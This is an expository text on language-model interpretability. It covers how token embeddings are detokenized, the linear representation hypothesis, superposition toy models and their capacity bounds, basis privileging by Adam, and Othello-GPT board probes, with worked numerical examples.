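Mallory sensibly calls only *some* token codes nominal. Renumbering the tokens shows that each number is arbitrary, but it doesn't change how words are split. In the example, "keys" and "key" share a token whatever its number. If the tokeniser gave "keys" its own token, the codes would no longer show the connection between the two words, and the model would have to learn it from the text.

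### What the rows record

Swapping the rows for "keys" and "cabinet" without changing their token IDs would make the model process every "keys" as if it were "cabinet". Elhage and colleagues observed that a matched rotation of the whole residual stream does not change the model's behavior, so the individual entries of a row mean little by themselves. But a rotation preserves the angles and distances between rows, which could carry information about the tokens.

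The best-known evidence for this is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers working with recurrent networks reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". For a toy version in two dimensions, put "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (3, 0) and "queen" at (3, 1). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (3,0) - (1,0) + (1,1) = (3,1)$$

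which is "queen". The second coordinate does the work of a gender direction. Results like this helped to inspire the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are encoded as directions.

Analogy tests apply the same arithmetic to real vectors and pick the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger test from 2016. The usual scoring is also generous, because it excludes the three words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the nearest vector is often "king".

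Even 30% is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way token numbers are. The drop counts against the idea that every relation between words has its own consistent direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on the embeddings, the test and the relation.

GPT-2's vocabulary table reflects how common its tokens are. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that rarer tokens have rows whose entries vary more (a rank correlation of −0.63 with frequency), which in effect makes the rows longer. Normalisation removes nearly all of the difference in length before the first attention block, so little of this apparent analogue code for rarity reaches attention. Frequency still affects the model through the direction of the rows, which measuring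 their length alone would miss. One attention head in the first layer tends to give rarer tokens higher scores, whichever token is attending (a correlation of −0.68).

### Putting words back together

The table has no row for a word that the tokeniser splits. GPT-2, for example, receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian". Early layers then seem to combine the pieces into a vector for the whole word at the position of its last piece, a process called *detokenization*. This can't happen at an earlier position, because the causal mask keeps earlier pieces from drawing on later ones.

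In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2's vectors distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A probe that classified each vector by its four nearest neighbours was right 89% of the time in the middle of the 7-billion-parameter model. It was right only 61% of the time on the second-to-last token, where the word was still incomplete, so familiar runs of tokens can't explain the whole result.

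They then took words that do have a row in the table and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the vector at "ts" should come to resemble the row for "cats". At the best layer, the original word's row was the closest in the table for more than 80% of words. When a typo caused the split, the figure was about 40%. In the successful cases, the model computes a vector near the word's row without ever receiving the token number normally used to look up that row.

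Real multi-token words have no row in the vocabulary table to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector led the model to repeat the word correctly.

A vector that merely listed the pieces could also pass that test. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give some reason to doubt that explanation. In two Llama models, they found that information about the individual tokens fades in early layers at the last position of multi-token words and names, such as "Neil Young". They suggest that models have an implicit vocabulary, which may include idioms such as "break a leg".

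Kaplan and colleagues also built new rows for the table out of these assembled vectors, using a small trained correction and leaving the rest of the model alone. This gives a direct test of whether the assembled vector can do a row's job. They compared it with the obvious shortcut of averaging the rows of the pieces. The figures are the share of next tokens that Llama 2 predicted correctly:

| Test text | Original vocabulary | New rows from assembled vectors | New rows from averaged pieces |
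|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Averaging does especially badly in Arabic. Whatever the early layers do with the pieces, it is more than taking their mean.

### Retrieval or composition?

Some of the process is visible in the weights. In GPT-2 the first layer receives token embeddings $e$ plus position vectors $p$, so, leaving aside normalisation, the query-key comparison splits into parts:

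$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top} = e_i M e_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M e_j^{\top} + e_i M p_j^{\top}$$

(GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to each query, which contributes two more terms.) The first term depends only on which two tokens are compared, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary without running the model on a text. In one head, the highest-scoring token for "iens" is "sap", as in "sapiens", and the second highest is "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position terms give nearby tokens higher scores, so "iens" will tend to attend to a "sap" just before it.

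The paper also tests how well each head's scores pick out the tokens that often come before a given token in real text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this head averaged 0.88, while another scored only 0.29. The measure somewhat overstates a head's ability, because common tokens come before almost everything and a head that simply favoured them would also score well. The individual pairs are more convincing. However, as the paper acknowledges, these terms don't explain what switches the joining off when a word has its own token and doesn't need joining to its neighbour.

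Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the next steps in Llama 2 by splitting single-token words in two and measuring how closely the late-layer vector at the second piece matched the vector for the intact word. A perfect match scores 1. Splitting "folder" after "fo" gives 0.94, but splitting "food" at the same point gives 0.51. A poor match affects the predictions. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts words like "technology", much as it would after the intact word, but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

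They then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. "Poor" and "error" can both end in the piece "or", so any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece. In such pairs, copying the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap in match between failed and successful splits. In pairs like "folder" and "food", which share their first piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the perceptron's output closed 53%. Attention carries information about the first piece, and the perceptron combines it with the second. As a control, they copied attention outputs between ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat". This closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

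Both studies find this division of labour, but they disagree about its second half. Kaplan and colleagues think the perceptrons retrieve the word from an inner lexicon. Their evidence is that removing the few perceptron outputs that resemble the whole word cuts successful reassembly from 85% to 18%. This is a little circular, because removing outputs that point towards the word is bound to make the result point less towards it. Their test with split country names is better. The model named the right capital 88% of the time, compared with 74% when they removed random perceptron outputs and 41% when they removed the ones resembling the country's name.

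Busigin and Pinter instead describe a continuous transformation. They scaled the perceptron's output from zero to its normal strength, and the match rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that the absence of any step rules out the retrieval of stored items. I don't think it does, because even if the perceptron retrieved a stored vector all or nothing, scaling that vector afterward could produce the same smooth curve. It would be better to vary the perceptron's input, say by moving gradually from the signal for "po" to the signal for "err", and look for a jump in the output.

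Some independent evidence suggests that models don't rely on a simple list of stored words. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) report in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before they assemble the whole word. The same piece can also end up with different vectors in different words, as "the" does in "they" and "either". If models have an inner lexicon, it seems to contain parts of words as well as whole ones.

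Busigin and Pinter found both stages in twelve models from eight families, so the general mechanism is not unique to Llama 2. Models with rotary position embeddings completed most of the process within one to five layers, while those with learned position vectors needed five to ten. But this method only works on words that have their own token, which excludes the rare words and names that depend most on being reassembled.

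### Inputs between tokens

The tokeniser supplies only vectors from the table, but the model's equations allow others. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) supplied such vectors to six models in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. In one experiment, they replaced a word's embedding with a mixture of the rows for "apples" and "bananas". As the share of banana grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the mixture was red shifted gradually from yes to no, while its answer to whether the mixture was a fruit remained yes.

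Every step from embedding to prediction is continuous, so the probability of "yes" can't jump, but it could still have changed very steeply. A trained model might have pushed each mixture towards the nearest fruit, much as a digital circuit pushes an in-between voltage towards one of two values. The gradual change suggests that Llama 3 doesn't do this, at least for these words.

Llama 3 and some of the other models most often gave "green" as the colour of mixtures near the midpoint between "apples" and "bananas". Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models have knowledge of a fruit between the two. But apples and bananas can both be green, which could explain the answer without an intermediate fruit. Suppose "apples" scores 3 for red, 2 for green and 0 for yellow, while "bananas" scores 0 for red, 2 for green and 3 for yellow. If a half-and-half mixture averages these scores, green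 gets 2 and red and yellow get 1.5 each.

Their other experiment stretches tokens in time. They give each token a duration $\ell_j$, normally 1, and multiply its attention weight accordingly:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\ell_j\, e^{s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{k \le i} \ell_k\, e^{s_{ik}/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

Llama 3 answers 4 when it is given a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentions. As the durations of the four tokens shrink, its answer drops to 3, then 2, then 1. Across the six models and 200 such questions, an average of 68% of the possible counts became the top answer at some duration. The figure would have been 26% if the answer had never changed. It was 89% for Llama 3 and only 35% for the first Gemma model.

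The paper calls this incompatible with a discrete interpretation of the models, but much of the effect follows from the formula. Four identical tokens of duration one half have a total weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as two tokens of normal length, and the experiment also compresses the position numbers to match. Later positions therefore receive nearly the same input as they would from two apples, and "2" is a reasonable answer to that input. The experiment shows that the models can handle inputs that did not occur in training, but not that they have learned a notion of half a word.

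Token numbers remain nominal despite both experiments. Averaging the numbers for "apples" and "bananas" would give the number of an unrelated token or of no token at all. The input code is discrete because the tokeniser can only choose rows from a finite table, but the model's later operations don't require vectors to match rows in that table.

### Boleda's synthesis

Symbolic theories describe language with separate categories and rules, while continuous theories use vectors and degrees of similarity. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models combine the two. Boleda thinks that models learn nearly discrete internal processing, mainly for grammar, and keep a more distributed form for the meanings of words. This claim is about what models learn, not the fact that discrete token numbers feed a continuous computation.

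The architecture allows for this because some nonlinear functions respond gradually to inputs near zero and almost like an on-off switch to large ones. In one of Boleda's examples, from an older translation network, changing a single neuron moved a French verb from the past tense to the present. In word embeddings, by contrast, the information is spread over many numbers. That much fits the evidence from the vocabulary table, where no single entry in a row stands for the word's meaning.

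Detokenization looks nearly discrete by Boleda's definition, although its values look continuous. For Boleda, a process is nearly discrete if a small part of the network has an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. Busigin and Pinter found that just three attention heads, whose function is fairly clear, account for most of the effect of attention in the second layer. Yet the output of these heads points only slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction. The results also vary by degree, from 0.94 for "folder" down to 0.51 for "food".

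The definition picks out *localised* processing, but a localised quantity can still vary smoothly. The French verb doesn't show whether the neuron acts like a switch either, because a translation has to use one tense or the other, so even a smooth change inside the network must at some point flip the word. A better test would be to change the neuron's activation in small steps and see whether the probability of the present tense rises gradually or all at once.

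Boleda admits that the definition is fuzzy and offers it as a first attempt. The abstract of a March 2026 talk, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language?* (Boleda, 2026), is more tentative. The title now has a question mark, and Boleda treats as known only that the architecture permits both kinds of processing, writing that how models use that freedom is "left to see".

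## Theory and toy models of features as directions

The larger gpt-oss model has to distinguish 201,088 tokens using vectors of 2,880 numbers. It may also need to represent other features, such as whether a text is in French, a subject is plural or a remark is sarcastic. If each feature needed its own entry in the vector, the model would run out of entries.

A feature can also be represented by a direction instead of a single entry in a vector. Suppose "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "plural" has the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). A vector with French at strength 1 and plural at strength 0.5 is then (1.0, 0.5). Its dot product is 1.0 with the French direction and 0.5 with the plural direction, so both strengths can be recovered exactly, even though no single entry represents either feature.

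A space of 2,880 dimensions can hold at most 2,880 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, and among a million random directions, the pair with the largest overlap would reach only about 0.13. Even these small overlaps may do some harm.

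### Versions of the hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the idea of features as directions under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. If $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i$$

A model may need many nonlinear steps to work out whether a remark is sarcastic, but the hypothesis is only that the result enters the vector as one term in a sum. Elhage and colleagues expected this because a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a term in a single step. They were less sure what a feature is. They preferred to define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

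The claim is also vague about how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating a *strong* version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a *weak* one, in which some are. One good counterexample would refute the strong version, and the circles in which some models arrange the days of the week are a leading candidate. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions. Even so, the hypothesis has become popular. Lee and colleagues count 447 new papers that used its name in 2025, up from two in 2022. They recommend stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset, and saying whether the claim is that the feature forms there or that the model uses it.

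In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the idea of features as directions more exact for concepts that pairs of words can express, such as gender in "king" and "queen". They distinguished three versions. In the *subspace* version, the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way for every such pair, though its length may vary. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls this condition cone-linearity. In the *measurement* version, a linear probe can read the concept from the vector. In the *intervention* version, adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the model's output.

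### Joining measurement and intervention

At the last layer, measurement follows from the softmax. Let $h$ be the final vector and $u$ a token's column in the unembedding matrix. The odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the ratio of two probabilities with the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot u_{\text{queen}} - h\cdot u_{\text{king}} = h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

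The difference between the two unembedding vectors therefore measures gender without training a probe. However, adding that difference to $h$ would not necessarily change only gender.

A toy vocabulary of four words shows the problem. Put "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), the French "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders. The table gives the effect of adding a vector to $h$ on the log-odds:

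| Vector added to $h$ | "queen" against "king" | "roi" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the gender difference | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the gender difference makes a queen more likely, but it also pushes the model towards French. Adding (1, −1) changes gender alone.

Park and colleagues connected the two vectors with a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can, are at right angles. Their concrete recipe uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the unembedding vectors:

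$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u\,\Sigma^{-1} v^{\top}$$

For the four words,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the gender difference (1, 0) by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (4, −4). Its dot product with the language difference (1, 1) is zero, so the two concepts are now perpendicular. It also points the same way as (1, −1), the vector that changed gender alone. This is an example of the general result, restated in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), that a causal inner product turns the vector that measures a concept into the one that steers it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space until the unembedding vectors spread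 equally in all directions, and then uses the ordinary dot product. The method is exact here because the four words combine the two concepts evenly, but real vocabularies are less regular.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every prediction stays the same if we multiply all the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix and the final vectors by its inverse transpose. This can greatly change the ordinary angles between unembedding vectors, so the predictions alone don't determine which angles are right, and researchers can choose the inner product.

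These results cover only the last layer, because the derivation requires a vector that goes straight into the unembedding matrix, and a vector from halfway up the model passes through many nonlinear steps first. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the proofs don't apply, and nobody has explained why. They also pass on the point that finding two concepts at right angles is weak support for the theory, since random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can produce the same result even when the concepts are not separable.

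### Which representations count as the same

The freedom to choose an inner product is part of a larger difficulty. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which changes of coordinates leave a representation "the same".

Researchers add a steering vector to activations and multiply activations by a probe's weights. If both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation, and adjusting the rest of the model to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But the steering vector must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings, so their cosine similarity falls to 0.8. A researcher who compares probes with steering vectors by cosine similarity therefore assumes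 that this rescaling is more than a change of description.

Claims about features differ in which changes of coordinates preserve them. A feature that occupies a two-dimensional subspace still does so after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Two perpendicular features stay perpendicular under rotation and uniform scaling, but uneven stretching can change the angle between them. The length of a steering vector is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations, reflections and shifts of the origin.

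The model's design limits where angles between vectors can be meaningful. Inside an attention head, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all the scores unchanged, at least without rotary embeddings. This can change the angle between two keys without changing what the model computes, so the computation doesn't determine that angle. Rotary embeddings restrict the allowed changes, but Yao and colleagues prove that they still don't fix the angles. In the residual stream, normalisation limits uneven stretching because it uses the vector's length, which stretching would alter. There is therefore a stronger case for treating angles as meaningful in the residual stream than at the keys or the unembedding.

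One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real. Yao and colleagues accept this but ask researchers for some evidence that the same angles appear in other training runs. That request seems fair, and few studies provide such evidence.

### Why a network would let features overlap

So far the overlap between directions has looked like a nuisance. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever choose it, and built a toy model with just one task, to squeeze $n$ feature strengths into a vector of $d$ numbers and then recover them:

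$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$. The bias $b$ shifts each output, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero. In the training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, giving more weight to features the experimenter marked as important.

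Without ReLU or the bias, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i (1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} (w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum rewards the model for giving each feature a vector of length one. The second penalizes *interference*, where the presence of one feature changes the value read out for another. Once this linear model has used all $d$ dimensions, the penalty for adding another feature always outweighs the reward, so the model keeps the $d$ most important features and drops the others.

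ReLU changes the balance. If just one feature is active, at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i \big(1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps now cause no error, because ReLU sets them to zero, and a slightly negative bias can remove small positive ones. This lets the model use *superposition*, which means storing more features than it has dimensions.

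The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with the directions 1 and −1. A positive number means the first feature is active, and a negative number means the second is. If both are active at full strength, they cancel and the output is zero for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is worthwhile for features that are either 0 or 1 and active with probability $p$. Storing one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the dimension gives $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is active one time in twenty, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

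On this code, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while ReLU approaches perfect recovery. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is missing.

### Five features in a plane

Five features in two dimensions make a better test. Their vectors have length one and are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72°, or 0.309, and features further apart have a dot product of cos 144°, or −0.809. Setting every bias to −0.309 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

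If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then $W^{\top}Wx$ is (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). Adding the bias gives (0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0). ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, so the output contains only feature 1, at strength 0.691.

If features 1 and 2 are both active, each receives 1 from itself and 0.309 from its neighbour, and the bias subtracts 0.309, so the model reconstructs both as exactly 1.0.

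Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. When both are active, each receives 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and is inactive, but it receives 0.309 from each. Of that 0.618 total, 0.309 remains after the bias, so feature 2 is the only one of the three with a nonzero output.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
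|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Longer vectors fix the error in the first row. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a single active feature is recovered as exactly 1, and Elhage and colleagues report that trained models do lengthen their vectors to compensate for the bias. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, both are still lost, and the false output for feature 2 grows to 0.447. When all five features are active at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the vector for no active features, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

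Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way, so the arrangement is only useful if two features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each feature is active half the time, only 16% do. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, and the results from trained models were consistent with this. These models represented five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, training gave two of them perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, four of them formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

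Which features occur together also affects their directions. Training tended to put features that always appeared together at right angles, where they can't interfere, and features that never appeared together in opposite directions, where interference would be harmless.

One can put a number on the sharing by comparing a feature's own vector with everything that falls along it:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

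Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one. For the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension. The five shares add up to the two dimensions available. In models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features clustered at a few such fractions, including one half for opposite pairs and two thirds for triangles.

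They suspected that these neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and there is some reason to agree. The forum post *Alternative models of superposition* describes a version whose loss counts only the errors on active features. Because this model is not penalised for wrongly outputting inactive features, it can fit dozens of features into two dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) keeps the original loss and distinguishes cases where features overlap but some are not represented from cases where every feature has a vector. The general tradeoff between sparsity and interference looks solid, but specific shapes such as pentagons seem less likely to appear in real language models.

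### Storing features and reading them

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of features a layer could hold in principle depends on whether the hypothesis means linear representation or linear accessibility. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* means that a dot product with some probe vector can read each feature back. Linear accessibility requires many more dimensions for the same number of features, though people often treat the two as one claim.

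Suppose there are $n$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at a time. The table gives the number of dimensions that can guarantee recovery for every such combination, leaving out constant factors:

| How the features are read | Enough dimensions | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear search for a sparse solution | $k\log(n/k)$ | |
| One fixed dot product per feature, within a set error | $k^2\log n$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\dfrac{n}{k}$ |

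The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size among all those that could have produced the vector. The second row is a new result. In both rows, the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially many. Doubling $k$, the number of features active at once, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search in the first row, but nearly quadruples the dimensions needed for the dot products in the second.

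The upper limit on the number of dimensions needed to read features with dot products comes from a construction that uses the same vector to store and read each feature. It keeps every overlap between two features' vectors below $\varepsilon/k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error and $k$ is the number of active features. The interference in any reading is then at most $k\times\varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$. Overlaps between random directions in $d$ dimensions shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

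The lower limit is harder to prove, because the stored directions don't need to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Store "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. A text with cat at 3 and happy at 2 has the vector (5, 2). The probe (1, −1) reads cat as 5 − 2 = 3, and the probe (0, 1) reads happy as 2, both without error. Each probe has to be perpendicular only to the *other* feature's stored direction. (These are the vectors from the king and queen example in new clothes, with storing and reading swapped.)

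Garg and colleagues therefore look at the full table of responses, with a row for each probe and a column for each stored direction. For the probes to work, the entries must be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. But the responses pass through only $d$ dimensions, so the table has rank at most $d$, and by a known theorem, a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for every large enough subset of the features. A counting argument about graphs then shows that some probe must respond noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and if those $k$ features are active together, their errors add up to more than the limit.

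They also prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function after each dot product doesn't help much. This is consistent with the toy model, where ReLU made all the difference, because the theorem requires success on every combination of $k$ features, while the toy model is trained only for good average performance. The pentagon allows any single feature to be read correctly but fails on half the pairs, which is fine if pairs hardly ever occur.

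The quadratic figure is probably more relevant for a transformer, since every neuron and attention head starts by taking dot products. A model could use several layers to unpack its features in a cleverer way, but it would have to learn how. Storing features is also easier than computing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on a family of logical tasks. The space needed to *store* the answers grows only with the logarithm of their number, while a network that has to *compute* them can handle at most about $d^2/\log d$.

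### Are any axes special?

In theory, no axis of the residual stream is special, because rotating the stream and its matrices together changes no prediction. The axes inside the perceptron do matter, and Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis* and reserve the word "neuron" for them. Without a privileged basis, a coordinate that varies with several unrelated features is not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along separate axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both coordinates depend on both features, even though the features stay perpendicular.

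In trained models, however, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute these values to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust the weights during training. They rule out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and rounding errors.

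The path training takes with Adam depends on the choice of axes for the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers giving how the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. If the first gradient is (3, 4), gradient descent moves along (3, 4), but Adam's division makes both entries about equal, so it moves along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which in the old axes is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the original gradient.

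*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured how rotating the coordinates before training affects fitted matrices. Rotation made no difference to gradient descent beyond rounding error, but it changed Adam's result by about a third of its size. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result. The rotated runs were no worse on average, so the original axes had no advantage for learning.

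Language models show the same dependence. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared ordinary Adam with versions that work in rotated coordinates, and found that the rotated versions had lower kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. *S2D* (2026), which reviews this evidence, cites excess kurtosis above 100 in models trained with Adam and far lower values with plain gradient descent, as well as an experiment in which rotating the basis removed the outliers without hurting performance.

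A model doesn't need these large coordinates, but it may use them once they exist. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that they generally work as a specialised module for predicting common tokens. A coordinate that is large because of the training algorithm can still carry information that affects the output, so a search for features in the residual stream should include these coordinates as well as directions that aren't aligned with a single coordinate.

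## Small transformers trained on worlds with known structure

A researcher can generate millions of board games, train a small transformer only on the lists of moves, and compare its activations with the board at every step. Such a complete comparison isn't possible for a large language model, because nobody can list all the facts behind the text it learns from.

### Othello-GPT and its board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs lies between two of their own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its 60 tokens represent every square except the middle four, which are filled at the start. It learned to predict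 the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves. The data contain no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules, and before training the tokens don't encode that C4 is next to B4 and far from H8.

After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open at C5, which make up about a quarter of the game tree. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

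Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes, which score each answer with a dot product, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong at best. The same nonlinear probes got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so their accuracy on the trained model didn't come just from computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

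Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model for a different feature. They asked whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the range of accuracies across layers:

| Feature | Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
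| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

(Li and colleagues' own linear probes did slightly better, at 77% to 80%.) The paper attributes the 90.9% to the starting embedding, which is probably a labelling error, because an embedding contains only the latest move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures for each layer, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

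Simple arithmetic explains the gap between the two linear probes. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $s$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times s$$

A disc is white when exactly one of $m$ and $s$ is −1, and no single direction can pick out a feature of this kind, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. A linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identifies all of them and guesses the color of each remaining disc at random will be right about 75% of the time, which is almost exactly the ceiling in the table.

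"Mine" and "yours" were the right labels to probe for, rather than the black and white that a person watching the game sees. They also suit the task better, because the rules of Othello treat the two players alike. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

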